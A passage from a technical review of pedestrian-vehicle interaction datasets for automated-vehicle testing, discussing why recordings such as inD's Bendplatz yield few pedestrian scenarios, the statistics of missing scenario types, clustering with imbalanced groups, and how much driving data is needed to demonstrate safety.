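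Recordings from development fleets can contain many pedestrians but few encounters. Bhattacharyya, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Euro-PVI*, compared several fleet datasets with their own recordings from Brussels and Leuven in Belgium. The Lyft data contain 605,000 pedestrians in 1,118 hours, nearly 100 times as many as the 6,177 in Euro-PVI. But most pedestrians and cyclists in the Lyft and nuScenes data never came within about 20 metres of the recording car, while most in Euro-PVI came within about 8 metres.

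In Euro-PVI, people and cars changed speed or direction most sharply near the point of closest approach. In the Lyft and nuScenes data, these changes depended little on distance, which suggests that most of the pedestrians were not responding to the recording car.

### What happened to the pedestrians at Bendplatz

After filtering, about 4 per cent of the pedestrians at Bendplatz remained, compared with 14 per cent of the vehicles and 15 per cent of the bicyclists. The inD dataset has more than 11,500 road users, and 28 per cent of them are at Bendplatz, which makes roughly 2,150 vehicles and 1,070 pedestrians and cyclists. If each of the 33 scenarios involved a different pedestrian, 4 per cent implies that there were about 800 pedestrians at Bendplatz before filtering.

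Vehicles outnumbered pedestrians by less than three to one, but each vehicle was 3.5 times as likely to remain after filtering. Together, these differences would produce about nine ego-to-vehicle scenarios for every ego-to-pedestrian scenario. The actual ratio was about eleven to one (369 to 33), presumably because some vehicles took part in more than one scenario. If pedestrians had remained at the same rate as vehicles, there would have been about 115 ego-to-pedestrian scenarios.

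Weber and colleagues suggest that the shares reflect how much risk each kind of road user is exposed to and how much each is willing to take. On this view, pedestrians avoid stepping out close to a car because they would be hurt worse than the driver in a collision. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the percentages, and the way the filter works may explain part of the difference instead.

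A car that follows another nearly always meets the filter's 1-metre distance limit because it drives over the same ground, and it usually meets the 3-second limit on post-encroachment time too. In UDRIVE, drivers in traffic slower than 50 kilometres per hour followed the car ahead at an average of about 1.7 seconds. At Bendplatz, 130 of the 369 vehicle scenarios are cars following one another. Cyclists riding in the lane can qualify in the same way, which may be why their share is so close to that of vehicles.

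A pedestrian normally has to cross the road to count as a scenario, so someone who walks along the pavement adds nothing to the total, however many cars they pass. Car-following explains only part of the difference, because without it there would still be 239 vehicle scenarios, seven times the number with pedestrians.

The 1-metre limit also removes some near misses that a tester would want. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, sees a car and stops half a metre short of its path. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, it extends 0.9 metres to either side of its centre, so the pedestrian's centre is at least 1.4 metres from the middle of the car's path. If the pedestrian then goes back to the pavement, the filter discards the encounter.

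The 3-second limit separates encounters that are almost identical. If a driver stops for a pedestrian and moves off gently once the person has cleared the car's path, the car may take two to three seconds to reach the spot where the pedestrian crossed, so the filter keeps the encounter. If the driver waits one more second, the filter drops it, though in both cases the driver behaved well and nobody was in danger.

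Naming scenarios after the nearest challenger can reduce the pedestrian count further. If a pedestrian crosses ahead of a car while another vehicle passes closer, the scenario can be grouped with the vehicle ones. Nobody has measured how often this happened at Bendplatz. Weber and colleagues reported the 33 scenarios for only one pair of limits, so the effect of looser limits is unknown.

In the UDRIVE data, a narrow definition excluded four-fifths of the valid collision warnings for pedestrians. Reviewers found that 351 of the 410 warnings were valid, meaning that the car was moving forward and a pedestrian was close by. Varotto and colleagues kept only the 69 in which the pedestrian was already crossing and the car was going straight ahead. They left out cars in curves, roundabouts and car parks, as well as cars changing lanes. These limits were sensible for a study of how drivers brake,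 but they excluded some cases that a developer would need for other tests.

### Driving where few people walk

Much driving takes place on roads with hardly any pedestrians. In the British and French part of UDRIVE, about a third of the driving hours were on roads with a speed limit above 80 kilometres per hour, and about half were on roads with a limit below 50. The study required participants to drive at least 10,000 kilometres a year, which probably favoured people who regularly travel on fast roads.

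The choice of street explains much more of the shortage than fast roads do. Even if all 470 collision warnings came from roads with a speed limit below 50, leaving out the other roads would only double the rate, to about one warning every seven hours. There is a twentyfold difference between the four inD intersections. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise attribute the low share of pedestrians in the Lyft data, 5.91 per cent of all tracks, to a fixed route that included little of the dense city.

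The count of 33 scenarios also depends on the choice of intersection. Frankenburg, another inD site, has about three times as many pedestrians and cyclists as Bendplatz. If filtering had kept a similar share of pedestrians there, Weber and colleagues would have had perhaps 100 scenarios. However, Frankenburg has a zebra crossing, and people may behave differently there.

A well-chosen site can supply far more encounters. The single Ann Arbor crossing that Chen and colleagues studied yielded 2,973, more than six times the number of collision warnings in the British and French sample.

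### Pedestrians who wait and drivers who slow down

Drivers and pedestrians also prevent close encounters by adjusting to each other early. Jansen and colleagues compared car speeds at three kinds of moment.

| Moment | Average speed (km/h) | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | 26 | 410 |
| Pedestrian in view, no collision warning | 15 | 1,640 |
| Same location as a collision warning, at another time | 29 | 1,419 |

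Drivers were going at about their normal speed for the location in the seconds before a collision warning, but far more slowly when pedestrians were in view and there was no warning. Jansen and colleagues suggest that drivers slow down when they see people, in case somebody steps out.

This is evidence for early yielding, but not proof. The 1,640 moments with pedestrians in view came from streets matched only by driver, type of intersection and speed limit. Traffic on a crowded shopping street is slow even when drivers aren't thinking about pedestrians. Comparing the same streets with and without people on them would be more convincing.

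Earlier roadside studies suggest that pedestrians do much of the waiting. In research that Jansen and colleagues review, three out of four drivers who encountered a pedestrian kept their speed or accelerated. One study found that 30 per cent of drivers gave way at pedestrian crossings, and another found that 12 to 20 per cent did. If most drivers keep going, most pedestrians have to wait for a gap, and those who wait for a long one never get close to a moving car.

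The Indianapolis data fit the explanation that pedestrians waiting to cross reduce the number of encounters. Of the 9,097 pedestrian videos, 1,636 show someone standing, and reviewers found a potential conflict in only 2.9 per cent of those, compared with 9.3 per cent for people walking and 16.4 per cent for people jogging. Some of those standing were probably waiting to cross, but others may have been waiting for a bus. Du and colleagues do not separate the two, so the effect of waiting on the number of encounters remains an inference.

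Few of the pedestrians in view in the Indianapolis study were crossing the road. Only 2,154 of the videos, or 24 per cent, show a crossing, and these account for 423 of the 773 potential conflicts. Most of the other pedestrians were walking along the road, with or against the traffic, or doing something else nearby.

### Pedestrians the sensors miss

Parked cars, poor light and software errors all remove pedestrians from the data, but it is difficult to say how many. Something blocked the view in 31 per cent of the 162 SHRP 2 pedestrian events, although the pedestrian was visible for more than two seconds on average. Haus (2021) likewise found that most pedestrians and cyclists were visible for at least a second before the crash, in *Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists*. These figures include only people whose encounters are in the data,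 so they leave out anyone who stayed behind a van until the car had passed.

Researchers can measure false detections by watching video of the alerts. In UDRIVE, 59 of the 410 collision warnings were invalid, as were about 10 per cent of the 344 pedestrian alerts that reviewers sampled. Varotto and colleagues warn that the sensor can mistake traffic signs and lamp posts for people. To find real pedestrians who never triggered an alert, researchers would have to watch hours of video that contains no alerts.

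Occlusion probably did little to lower the count of 33 scenarios at Bendplatz, because the drone filmed from above. The UDRIVE pedestrian count excluded 2,405 hours of driving, more than a quarter of the total, because of darkness.

### The people and situations that are rarer still

The shortage of encounters is more serious for testers who need a particular kind of pedestrian. Of the 69 UDRIVE crossings, 54 involved adults or groups of adults, five involved teenagers, one involved a child and one involved an elderly person. The reviewers could not tell the age in the other eight. Jansen and colleagues note that people aged 5 to 19 and those over 65 are at higher risk of injury or death, so some of the pedestrians who most need protection appear least often in the recordings.

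In the Indianapolis study, 69 of the 9,097 videos show children without an adult. Reviewers found a potential conflict in 16 of them, or 23 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of videos showing one adult. Du and colleagues conclude that children on their own are at elevated risk. That is believable, but with only 69 videos the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 34 per cent, and 16 cases are too few to build a varied set of tests.

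The available counts don't show how many wheelchair users the cars encountered. Varotto and colleagues record age, gender, group size, location and where the person was looking, but nothing about mobility aids. The Indianapolis reviewers sorted people into walking, standing, jogging, skating, entering or leaving a vehicle, and "other". Wheelchair users could be among the thousand or so cases in "other". This omission is important because an automated vehicle may need to recognise a wheelchair and predict its speed.

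*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Data Dictionary and Analysis Protocol* (2024), a Virginia Tech report, sets out a more detailed way to code existing video. Reviewers record the pedestrian's behaviour, location, glances, distractions and impairments before, during and after an encounter. Better coding can recover information about pedestrians already in the recordings, but it doesn't increase the number filmed.

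The largest gap is at night. All 69 UDRIVE crossings took place in daylight because the sensor needed it, and the drone team in Aachen flew only in good light. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. Jansen and colleagues put the share in darkness at 51 per cent for 24 European countries. Daylight recordings therefore leave out the conditions in which at least half of pedestrian deaths occur. Bad weather is also rare, occurring in only five of the 69 UDRIVE crossings.

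The evidence on crossings away from crosswalks is more mixed. Pedestrians crossed where there was no marked crossing in 25 of the 69 UDRIVE cases (36 per cent). That is far below the share in Petersson and colleagues' German crash data, but close to the share in their Swedish data.

In Indianapolis, by contrast, reviewers put only 177 of the 9,097 videos and 31 of the 773 potential conflicts in the crosswalk category. Most pedestrians and most potential conflicts in the data were away from crosswalks. One category, much of it car parks, school areas and residential developments, had a potential-conflict rate of 14.5 per cent, about twice the rate in ordinary urban areas. A dataset limited to intersections contains none of these places.

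### Datasets made for studying pedestrians

Researchers can collect more pedestrian encounters by recording in places where pedestrians are common and keeping only the relevant segments. Several teams have done this, and their datasets contain many more useful encounters per hour than recordings of ordinary driving.

| Dataset | Filming | What the team published | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | About 240 hours from cars in five places | 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds | 686 with crossing labels, about 2,100 others |
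| PIE | Car camera in Toronto | Six hours of video | 1,842 |
| Euro-PVI | Up to 8 hours a day for two weeks in Brussels and Leuven | 2.2 hours in 1,077 scenes | 6,177 |
| PINNS | More than 100 hours from surveillance cameras in four places | More than 500 short sequences | 457 |

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016) presents clips in which pedestrians and drivers have to take account of each other. The clips last about 30 to 90 minutes in total, less than 1 per cent of what the team filmed. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) lists the locations as North York in Canada, Kremenchuk and Lviv in Ukraine, Hamburg and New York. Only a few clips show night, sunrise or sunset.

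The team then made PIE, which has longer recordings and includes the car's speed, location and heading. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) reports that it has 1,842 annotated pedestrians. PIE also labels the intention to cross separately from crossing itself, so researchers can find people who wanted to cross but waited. A filter like the one at Bendplatz would exclude many of these people. PIE's weakness is its lack of variety. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the team filmed only in Toronto and only in clear weather.

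JAAD and PIE mark each pedestrian with a box in the camera image. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the tracks in PIE have no three-dimensional positions. To calculate a post-encroachment time, an analyst would first have to estimate how far away each person was. Developers mainly use the two datasets to train and compare programs that predict whether somebody is about to cross. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) still used them as its test sets.

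The Euro-PVI driver had instructions to return to places such as transport hubs at peak hours. A second person in the car tagged every interaction, defined as an event in which the car or a person outside it changes speed or direction because of the other. The car carried lidar, so the tracks have real-world positions. This makes Euro-PVI the closest of the four datasets to what a developer needs to build ego-to-pedestrian scenarios, but it contains only 2.2 hours of data from two Belgian cities.

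Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, used public surveillance video instead of driving data. The video came from four places, including a crossroads in Wyoming, another in Tokyo and a street in Surat Thani, Thailand. Calibration data was not available for the cameras, so the team matched 10 to 15 points in each image to a satellite map and used them to convert image positions into ground positions, with an average error of 0.28 metres. Their dataset, PINNS, includes night, rain and snow, which most of the other datasets lack.

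The team behind PINNS kept only stretches with dense interaction between pedestrians and vehicles, and left out anything stationary as background. This simplifies the data, but it would also exclude a person who stands at the kerb throughout a clip because no driver gives way. PINNS is also small, with 457 pedestrians from four places. Peng and colleagues tested a standard prediction program on it and found an average error of 0.96 metres for pedestrians, against 0.22 to 0.71 metres in five older recordings of people walking without traffic. They attribute the difference to the complexity of close encounters, but the small amount of training data could also have contributed.

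### What selecting the sites costs

Each of these teams increased the number of encounters by choosing particular places, times or clips, and those choices determine how common an event appears. Researchers often use a subset of JAAD in which most people are crossing or about to cross, while the full dataset adds about 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing. In *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020), crossings make up 20 per cent of the JAAD training sequences (807 of 3,955) and 25 per cent of those from PIE (995 of 3,980). These shares don't measure how likely a pedestrian beside an ordinary road is to cross.

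A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a car has four close encounters an hour outside railway stations and one every ten hours elsewhere, and spends 1 per cent of its time outside stations. Its overall rate is:

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.139 encounters per hour

A team that did half its filming outside stations would record 2.05 encounters per hour, about 15 times the rate in ordinary driving. The team could correct for this if it knew what share of ordinary driving takes place near stations. It would need the same information for every other condition it had selected, such as time of day or weather.

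Selecting clips makes the correction harder still. To estimate a frequency from JAAD's 346 clips, an analyst would need to know how many similar moments the team left in the other 240 hours. Peng and colleagues also balanced times of day and types of weather in PINNS, so the share of rainy scenes doesn't reflect how often it rained. UDRIVE's 470 collision warnings are much better for estimating a rate because the sensor applied the same rule to every daylight hour.

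Data from selected sites can still show how people behave once an encounter begins, which developers need to know to build a simulator, but they have to be careful about applying the results elsewhere. UDRIVE drivers were much slower where pedestrians were in view, and in Indianapolis the rate of potential conflict rose from 7.6 per cent with one adult to 10.3 per cent with three or more. If developers used vehicle speeds from crowded station streets to test a car on a quiet road, the car would approach a lone, unexpected pedestrian unrealistically slowly.

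## What can be learned from a few dozen pedestrian scenarios?

The 33 ego-to-pedestrian scenarios from Bendplatz are real events, and a tester can replay any of them. They also give a rough idea of how common the most frequent kinds of crossing are. If 12 of the 33 pedestrians had come from the driver's right, the best estimate of that share would be 36 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 20 to 55 per cent. Car-following makes up a similar share, 35 per cent, of the 369 ego-to-vehicle scenarios, but with that larger sample the range is only about 30 to 40 per cent.

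Thirty-three scenarios are too few to show which types of pedestrian encounter happen at the intersection, or to check whether an algorithm has grouped them sensibly.

### What the Bendplatz study shows about pedestrians

Weber and colleagues had no reference labels for pedestrians, so they give no accuracy figure for the pedestrian clusters. They plot randomly chosen trajectories from only one cluster and treat the similarity between them as a preliminary sign that the method also works for pedestrians.

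A plot of one cluster is weak evidence of how good the whole result is, because clusters from the same run can differ widely in accuracy. Among the 20 vehicle clusters, one had an accuracy of 0.98 and another 0.35. The pedestrian plot also can't show whether similar crossings ended up in a different cluster.

### How likely a type is to be missing

Suppose one type of encounter makes up a share p of all pedestrian encounters at an intersection, and a dataset contains n independent encounters. The chance that the dataset contains no example of that type is:

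(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to Bendplatz and to a dataset of 77 encounters from *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), which used recordings of a staggered zebra crossing. The researchers kept only pedestrians walking in one direction who met exactly one vehicle. Small yields are therefore not unique to Bendplatz.

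| Share of encounters that belong to the type | Chance of missing it in 33 | In 77 | In 369 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 51% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 72% | 46% | 2% |

If, for example, 1.5 per cent of the pedestrian encounters at Bendplatz involved a child, a sample of 33 encounters would have a 61 per cent chance of including no children.

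The formula can also be solved for p. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives a p of roughly 3/n when p is small. The exact value is 8.7 per cent for 33 scenarios and 0.8 per cent for 369. A tester who finds no wheelchair user among 33 encounters can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that wheelchair users account for less than 8.7 per cent of encounters.

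That limit applies to one type chosen in advance. If there were 20 types, each with a 5 per cent share, a sample of 33 would miss 3.7 of them on average, so a limit that covers every unseen type at once must be higher. Painsky derives one that holds however many types exist. It is about 14 per cent for 33 scenarios and 1.9 per cent for 369.

Another approach estimates the combined share of all unseen types. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If four types at Bendplatz had one scenario each, the estimate would be 4/33, or 12 per cent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can reach about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of observations. The typical error would then be 4 percentage points for 369 scenarios but 14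 points for 33, which is larger than the 12 per cent estimate and could make it almost worthless.

The estimate also depends on how the scenarios are grouped into types. If an algorithm puts each of the 33 scenarios in its own cluster, every type has been seen only once and the estimate is 100 per cent.

One example of a scenario type is rarely enough to test a vehicle on it or to form a cluster. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends Good and Turing's idea to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. If the minimum is three, a type that makes up 5 per cent of scenarios has only a 23 per cent chance of reaching it in a sample of 33.

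If a type of pedestrian encounter accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, it takes about 300 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that type at least once. That is nine times as many as Bendplatz yielded, and it assumes that the mix of types stays the same.

### What happens to small groups in clustering

Accuracy levelled off at 41 vehicle clusters, which contain nine scenarios each on average. At that average size, the 33 pedestrian scenarios would fill fewer than four clusters.

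Real clusters are also uneven. Weber and colleagues' 20 vehicle clusters range in size from 2 to 79. If pedestrian encounters also came in 20 types with the same proportions, 11 of the types would each have an expected count below one in a sample of 33, and the sample would miss about seven types.

The clustering algorithm and its settings determine how a crossing type with only one or two recordings is grouped. Hierarchical clustering keeps an unusual crossing separate if the user asks for many clusters, but merges it with a more common type if the user asks for few. K-means often puts it in the nearest large group. DBSCAN labels it as noise unless it has enough close neighbours. In each case, an analyst can't tell from the clustering alone whether the crossing was a rare type, an odd version of a common one or a tracking error.

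Small clusters also make it hard to choose a representative scenario. Developers often want one per cluster, and Watanabe and colleagues take the most central one. In a cluster of two, neither scenario is more central, so their method picks one at random.

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, tested how many cases clustering needs. They generated data with known groups, clustered it, and counted how often the average silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are, reached 0.5. They recommend 20 to 30 cases per expected group. By that standard, the 33 pedestrian scenarios are enough for one group, and the 369 vehicle scenarios for only 12 to 18.

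*Phenotype-Agnostic Molecular Subtyping of Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a medical study, uses a rule of thumb of ten cases per variable per cluster, which leads to a similar answer. If crossings are described by vehicle speed, walking speed and time gap, each cluster would need 30 scenarios.

Dalmaijer and colleagues found that larger samples did not help much when groups overlapped. For groups of equal size, K-means worked reliably when the group centres were about four standard deviations apart. If speeds within each group had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, the averages would have to differ by 1.2 metres per second. K-means could then reliably separate people walking at 1.5 metres per second from people running at 2.7, but it could not reliably separate them from slower walkers, who matter more to a tester. Smaller differences in several variables can add up to the required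 distance.

Unequal groups were harder still. When one group had 90 per cent of the cases and the other 10 per cent, HDBSCAN detected the grouping in at most 6 per cent of runs with 20 cases and at most 25 per cent with 40, however far apart the groups were. K-means detected the two groups much more often, but with fewer than 80 cases it sorted individual cases no better than assigning them all to the larger group would. These simulations used two variables and bell-shaped groups, so they are only a guide for traffic data.

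### Why pedestrians disappear among vehicles

Putting all 402 vehicle and pedestrian scenarios into one analysis would make the sample larger, but only 8 per cent of it would involve pedestrians. K-means and Ward's method, which Weber and colleagues used, tend to produce clusters of similar size even when the real groups differ in size, so part of a large group ends up mixed with a small one. Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues (2017) call this the uniform effect in *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data*.

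The effect follows from what K-means minimises, which is the sum of squared distances between scenarios and their cluster centres. Take a simplified case with two variables. The ego vehicle's speed has the same bell-shaped spread, with standard deviation s, in both vehicle and pedestrian scenarios. The other variable, such as the challenger's speed, differs by an amount d between the two types. K-means can form two clusters in two obvious ways:

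- Splitting all 402 scenarios into slow and fast ego vehicles reduces the sum by 0.64 × 402 × s², or about 256 s².
- Separating pedestrians from vehicles reduces it by (369 × 33 / 402) × d², or about 30 d².

Separating the pedestrians gives the larger reduction only if d is more than 2.9 times s. With 201 scenarios of each type, d would only need to be more than 1.6 times s. The pedestrians are harder to separate only because there are fewer scenarios with them.

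Using more clusters can help. Brodinova and colleagues give an example with one large and two small groups, which K-means mixed up when it used three clusters. With six clusters, it found both small groups correctly and split the large one into four. Their method, IClust, therefore starts with many clusters, then merges neighbouring ones if their data points are about equally dense. It handles unequal groups well if the small ones have enough members for their density to be measured, but two or three recordings are too few for it to identify a reliable type.

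Fuzzy clustering, which lets a case belong partly to several clusters, is a less promising remedy. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend it, and it was more powerful than ordinary K-means in their tests with equal groups. But with 20 cases in a 90/10 mix and centres five standard deviations apart, it detected the grouping in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 92 per cent for ordinary K-means. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) likewise reports that the uniform effect is stronger in fuzzy K-means. The paper also explains that imbalance is harder to correct in clustering than in classification, because an engineer with labelled data knows which class is rare and can give it more weight, while in clustering nobody knows the group sizes beforehand.

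Overall accuracy would not reveal an algorithm's failure on pedestrian scenarios. An algorithm that sorted all 369 vehicle scenarios correctly and all 33 pedestrian scenarios incorrectly would still be 92 per cent accurate.

### Why the usual checks fail with 33 scenarios

Suppose someone labelled the 33 pedestrian scenarios and calculated accuracy as Weber and colleagues did for vehicles. Each cluster has at least one scenario that carries its most frequent label, so with 20 clusters, at least 20 scenarios would match. Accuracy would therefore be at least 20/33, or 61 per cent, even if the clusters were meaningless. For the 369 vehicle scenarios, the minimum with 20 clusters is 35 per cent, the same as with a single cluster.

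Testing the clusters on scenarios left out of the clustering avoids this, but there are too few scenarios to do it well. Setting aside ten leaves 23 for clustering. A scenario type that makes up 5 per cent of encounters then has only a 28 per cent chance of appearing in both sets. If the clusters suited eight of the ten test scenarios, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

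A held-out test is still worthwhile where the data allow it. In their 2025 motorway study, Roßberg and colleagues formed clusters from 9,841 scenarios and tested them on another 4,217. With 64 clusters, the average entropy, where 0 means an unmixed cluster, was 0.042 on the training scenarios and 0.56 on the held-out ones. The clusters were much more mixed on new data, even though the training set was about 300 times the size of the Bendplatz pedestrian sample.

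A stability check needs no labels and no held-out data. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* describes one in which researchers cluster many random subsets of the data and look for groupings that recur. It is meant for the common case where researchers have only one sample and cannot collect another.

At Bendplatz, subsets of 22 scenarios would overlap heavily, with any two sharing about 15. Any type of crossing missing from the 33 recordings would also be missing from every subset. If the recordings happened to include nobody who crossed with a gap of between 2 and 3 seconds, for example, the groups on either side of that range would look stable. Real but rare types would look unstable, because if a type had two recordings, both would appear in only 44 per cent of the subsets.

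### Thirty-three scenarios from one place

The formula for missed types assumes independent encounters, and encounters at one intersection aren't independent. Three friends who cross together can produce three scenarios with the same car, and one pedestrian who makes a queue of cars stop can produce several more. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

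Here m is the average group size and r measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the members of a group are. If the Bendplatz scenarios came in groups of three with r = 0.5, the 33 would give about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the limit for an unseen type would rise from 8.7 to about 17 per cent. The group size and r value in this example are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.

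The scenarios also share an intersection layout and a city, and all come from a few short drone flights in good weather. Longer filming at Bendplatz would reduce the effect of any single flight, but it would never show a pedestrian crossing against a red light, because the intersection has no traffic lights.

Combining datasets shows the influence of place. *Characterizing Structured versus Unstructured Environments based on Pedestrians' and Vehicles' Motion Trajectories* (2025) clustered data from several pedestrian-vehicle datasets using 13 features of how people and vehicles moved. For most datasets, all the data fell into a single cluster. For instance, four scenes from a university campus formed one cluster. The inD data had the highest average vehicle speed and the most vehicles per pedestrian of all the datasets. These clusters describe types of place, which is useful for deciding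 where a vehicle may drive, but they do not separate different kinds of encounter.

Pedestrian encounters can differ even between similar road layouts. Peng and colleagues compared a crossroads in Wyoming with one in Tokyo and found that pedestrians and vehicles came closer together in Tokyo.

### Which remedies add information

Clustering each type of road user separately, as Weber and colleagues did, is sensible because it removes the uniform effect between vehicles and pedestrians. But the pedestrian sample is still only 33, and common crossings can obscure rare ones within it. Other researchers have left pedestrians out. *Trajectory-Based Clustering of Real-World Urban Driving Sequences with Multiple Traffic Objects*, an earlier paper by Ries and colleagues, covers all four inD intersections but clusters only the vehicle trajectories.

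Pooling sites adds information. Combining Bendplatz with the roughly 100 scenarios that the Frankenburg intersection might yield would lower the limit for an unseen type from 8.7 to about 2.2 per cent. Researchers in Minnesota collected more than 3,300 interactions between drivers and pedestrians at 18 intersections without traffic lights, as *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023) reports.

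For anything that depends on the site, however, the sample size is 18, not 3,300. If 5 per cent of intersections had some feature that changes how people cross, such as a school entrance, a random sample of 18 would miss it 40 per cent of the time. State transport staff helped select the Minnesota sites for variety rather than at random. This makes a missing feature less likely, but it also means the pooled shares do not describe the state's intersections as a whole.

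Pooling also introduces differences between sites, which single-site studies avoid. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, trained a program to predict pedestrians' paths using only the Frankenburg recordings, which total about four hours. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing at other sites.

A better use of several sites is to cluster each one separately and see whether the same groups appear. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) provides scores for how well the whole result and individual clusters replicate, with estimates of their uncertainty. A group of crossings that recurred at Bendplatz and Frankenburg would be much more convincing than one that persisted under resampling at Bendplatz alone. Each site would need enough scenarios to cluster.

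Resampling the pedestrian scenarios adds no new behaviour. Copying each of them 11 times would give 363, almost as many as the vehicle scenarios, and K-means would then give the two types similar weight. But putting 363 into the formula for missed types would give a limit of 0.8 per cent, when the correct limit is still 8.7 per cent.

Labels add a different kind of information by marking which differences between scenarios matter. *Traffic Scenario Clustering by Iterative Optimisation of Self-Supervised Networks* (2021) uses labelled traffic scenarios to guide the clustering of unlabelled ones. Weber and colleagues also planned to add labels to their pipeline.

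The best evidence for this approach is the 2026 study by Roßberg and colleagues, which used 16,768 motorway lane changes. Without expert knowledge, the clusters were almost completely mixed, with an average entropy of 3.01 out of a possible 3.32. Adding expert knowledge reduced the average entropy to 1.24. Some of this improvement was inevitable, since they trained the network to predict the same behaviour labels they used to measure entropy. The results also improved in a separate test with an added irrelevant vehicle, which is more persuasive. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the recordings alone were not varied enough for reliable clustering, although they had about 500 times as many scenarios as the Bendplatz pedestrian sample.

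Labelling can't identify a type of scenario that nobody recorded, and it reintroduces the expert categories that clustering was meant to avoid. These limits hardly matter with 33 scenarios, because one person could look at every trajectory in an afternoon, describe each crossing and mark the unusual ones for testing.

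## How much driving data is enough?

The amount of data needed depends on what a developer wants to show. Developers need enough kilometres of driving to show a low crash rate, or enough recorded scenarios to show that a test catalogue includes every type of scenario. In both cases, the rarest event that matters largely determines the amount.

### Kilometres without a collision

Suppose human drivers have one collision every D kilometres on average, and collisions occur independently at a constant rate. The chance that a vehicle with the same rate drives n kilometres without a collision is:

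e^(−n/D)

If human drivers average one collision every D kilometres, an automated vehicle has to drive about three times D without a collision before a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it does at least as well. A vehicle that averaged one collision every D kilometres would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, applies this to Germany, where crash statistics suggest one collision every 3.85 million kilometres. The vehicle would have to drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision.

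The 11.6 million kilometres is enough only if the vehicle has no collisions. With one collision, the required distance rises to about 18 million kilometres, and with two, to about 24 million. A vehicle exactly as safe as the human average would complete the 11.6 million kilometres without a collision only 5 per cent of the time, and even one ten times safer would do so only 74 per cent of the time. Burton adds that the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software or the place where the vehicle drives.

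The distance needed also depends on which collisions are counted. The Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 kilometres, is seven times the German rate, presumably because the two statistics count different events. At the Michigan rate, 1.6 million kilometres would be enough. A tester can therefore shorten the test by counting minor collisions, but the test then provides less evidence about serious ones.

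Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries in the United States. If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, which is close to the US rate, an automated vehicle would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Showing that a vehicle is slightly better than human drivers takes far longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the required distances range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test driving alone cannot show that a vehicle is safe before it goes on sale.

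Fleets were small in 2016. Waymo launched its first commercial robotaxi service in December 2018 (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*). Larger fleets collect miles faster, but they collect most of them after launch, too late to help a regulator decide whether to allow it.

Zhao and colleagues also review methods that form an initial belief about a system from earlier evidence, such as how its developers built and checked it, and update that belief with each mile driven. The cautious versions use only the earlier evidence that the assessor can defend and report the most pessimistic result consistent with it. Using earlier evidence can reduce the driving distance needed, but nobody has settled which evidence is strong enough to use for automated vehicles.

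Mileage is an especially poor guide to how many critical pedestrian encounters a dataset will contain. Over 11.6 million kilometres (7.2 million miles), a vehicle would have about 1,900 safety-critical pedestrian events at the UDRIVE rate, but only about 35 pedestrian crashes and near-crashes at the SHRP 2 rate.

### Waiting for every type to appear

Scenario-based testing needs a different rule for when to stop collecting data, because the tester wants to know whether real traffic contains a type of scenario missing from the recordings. Hauer and colleagues treat this as the coupon collector's problem, an example of which is working out how many random football stickers a collector has to buy to complete an album.

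Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share of the total.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a chosen probability p_new, and scale the other shares down so that everything still adds up to 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared at least once, and note how many draws that took.
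4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the number of draws, S, within which 95 per cent of the simulations were complete.

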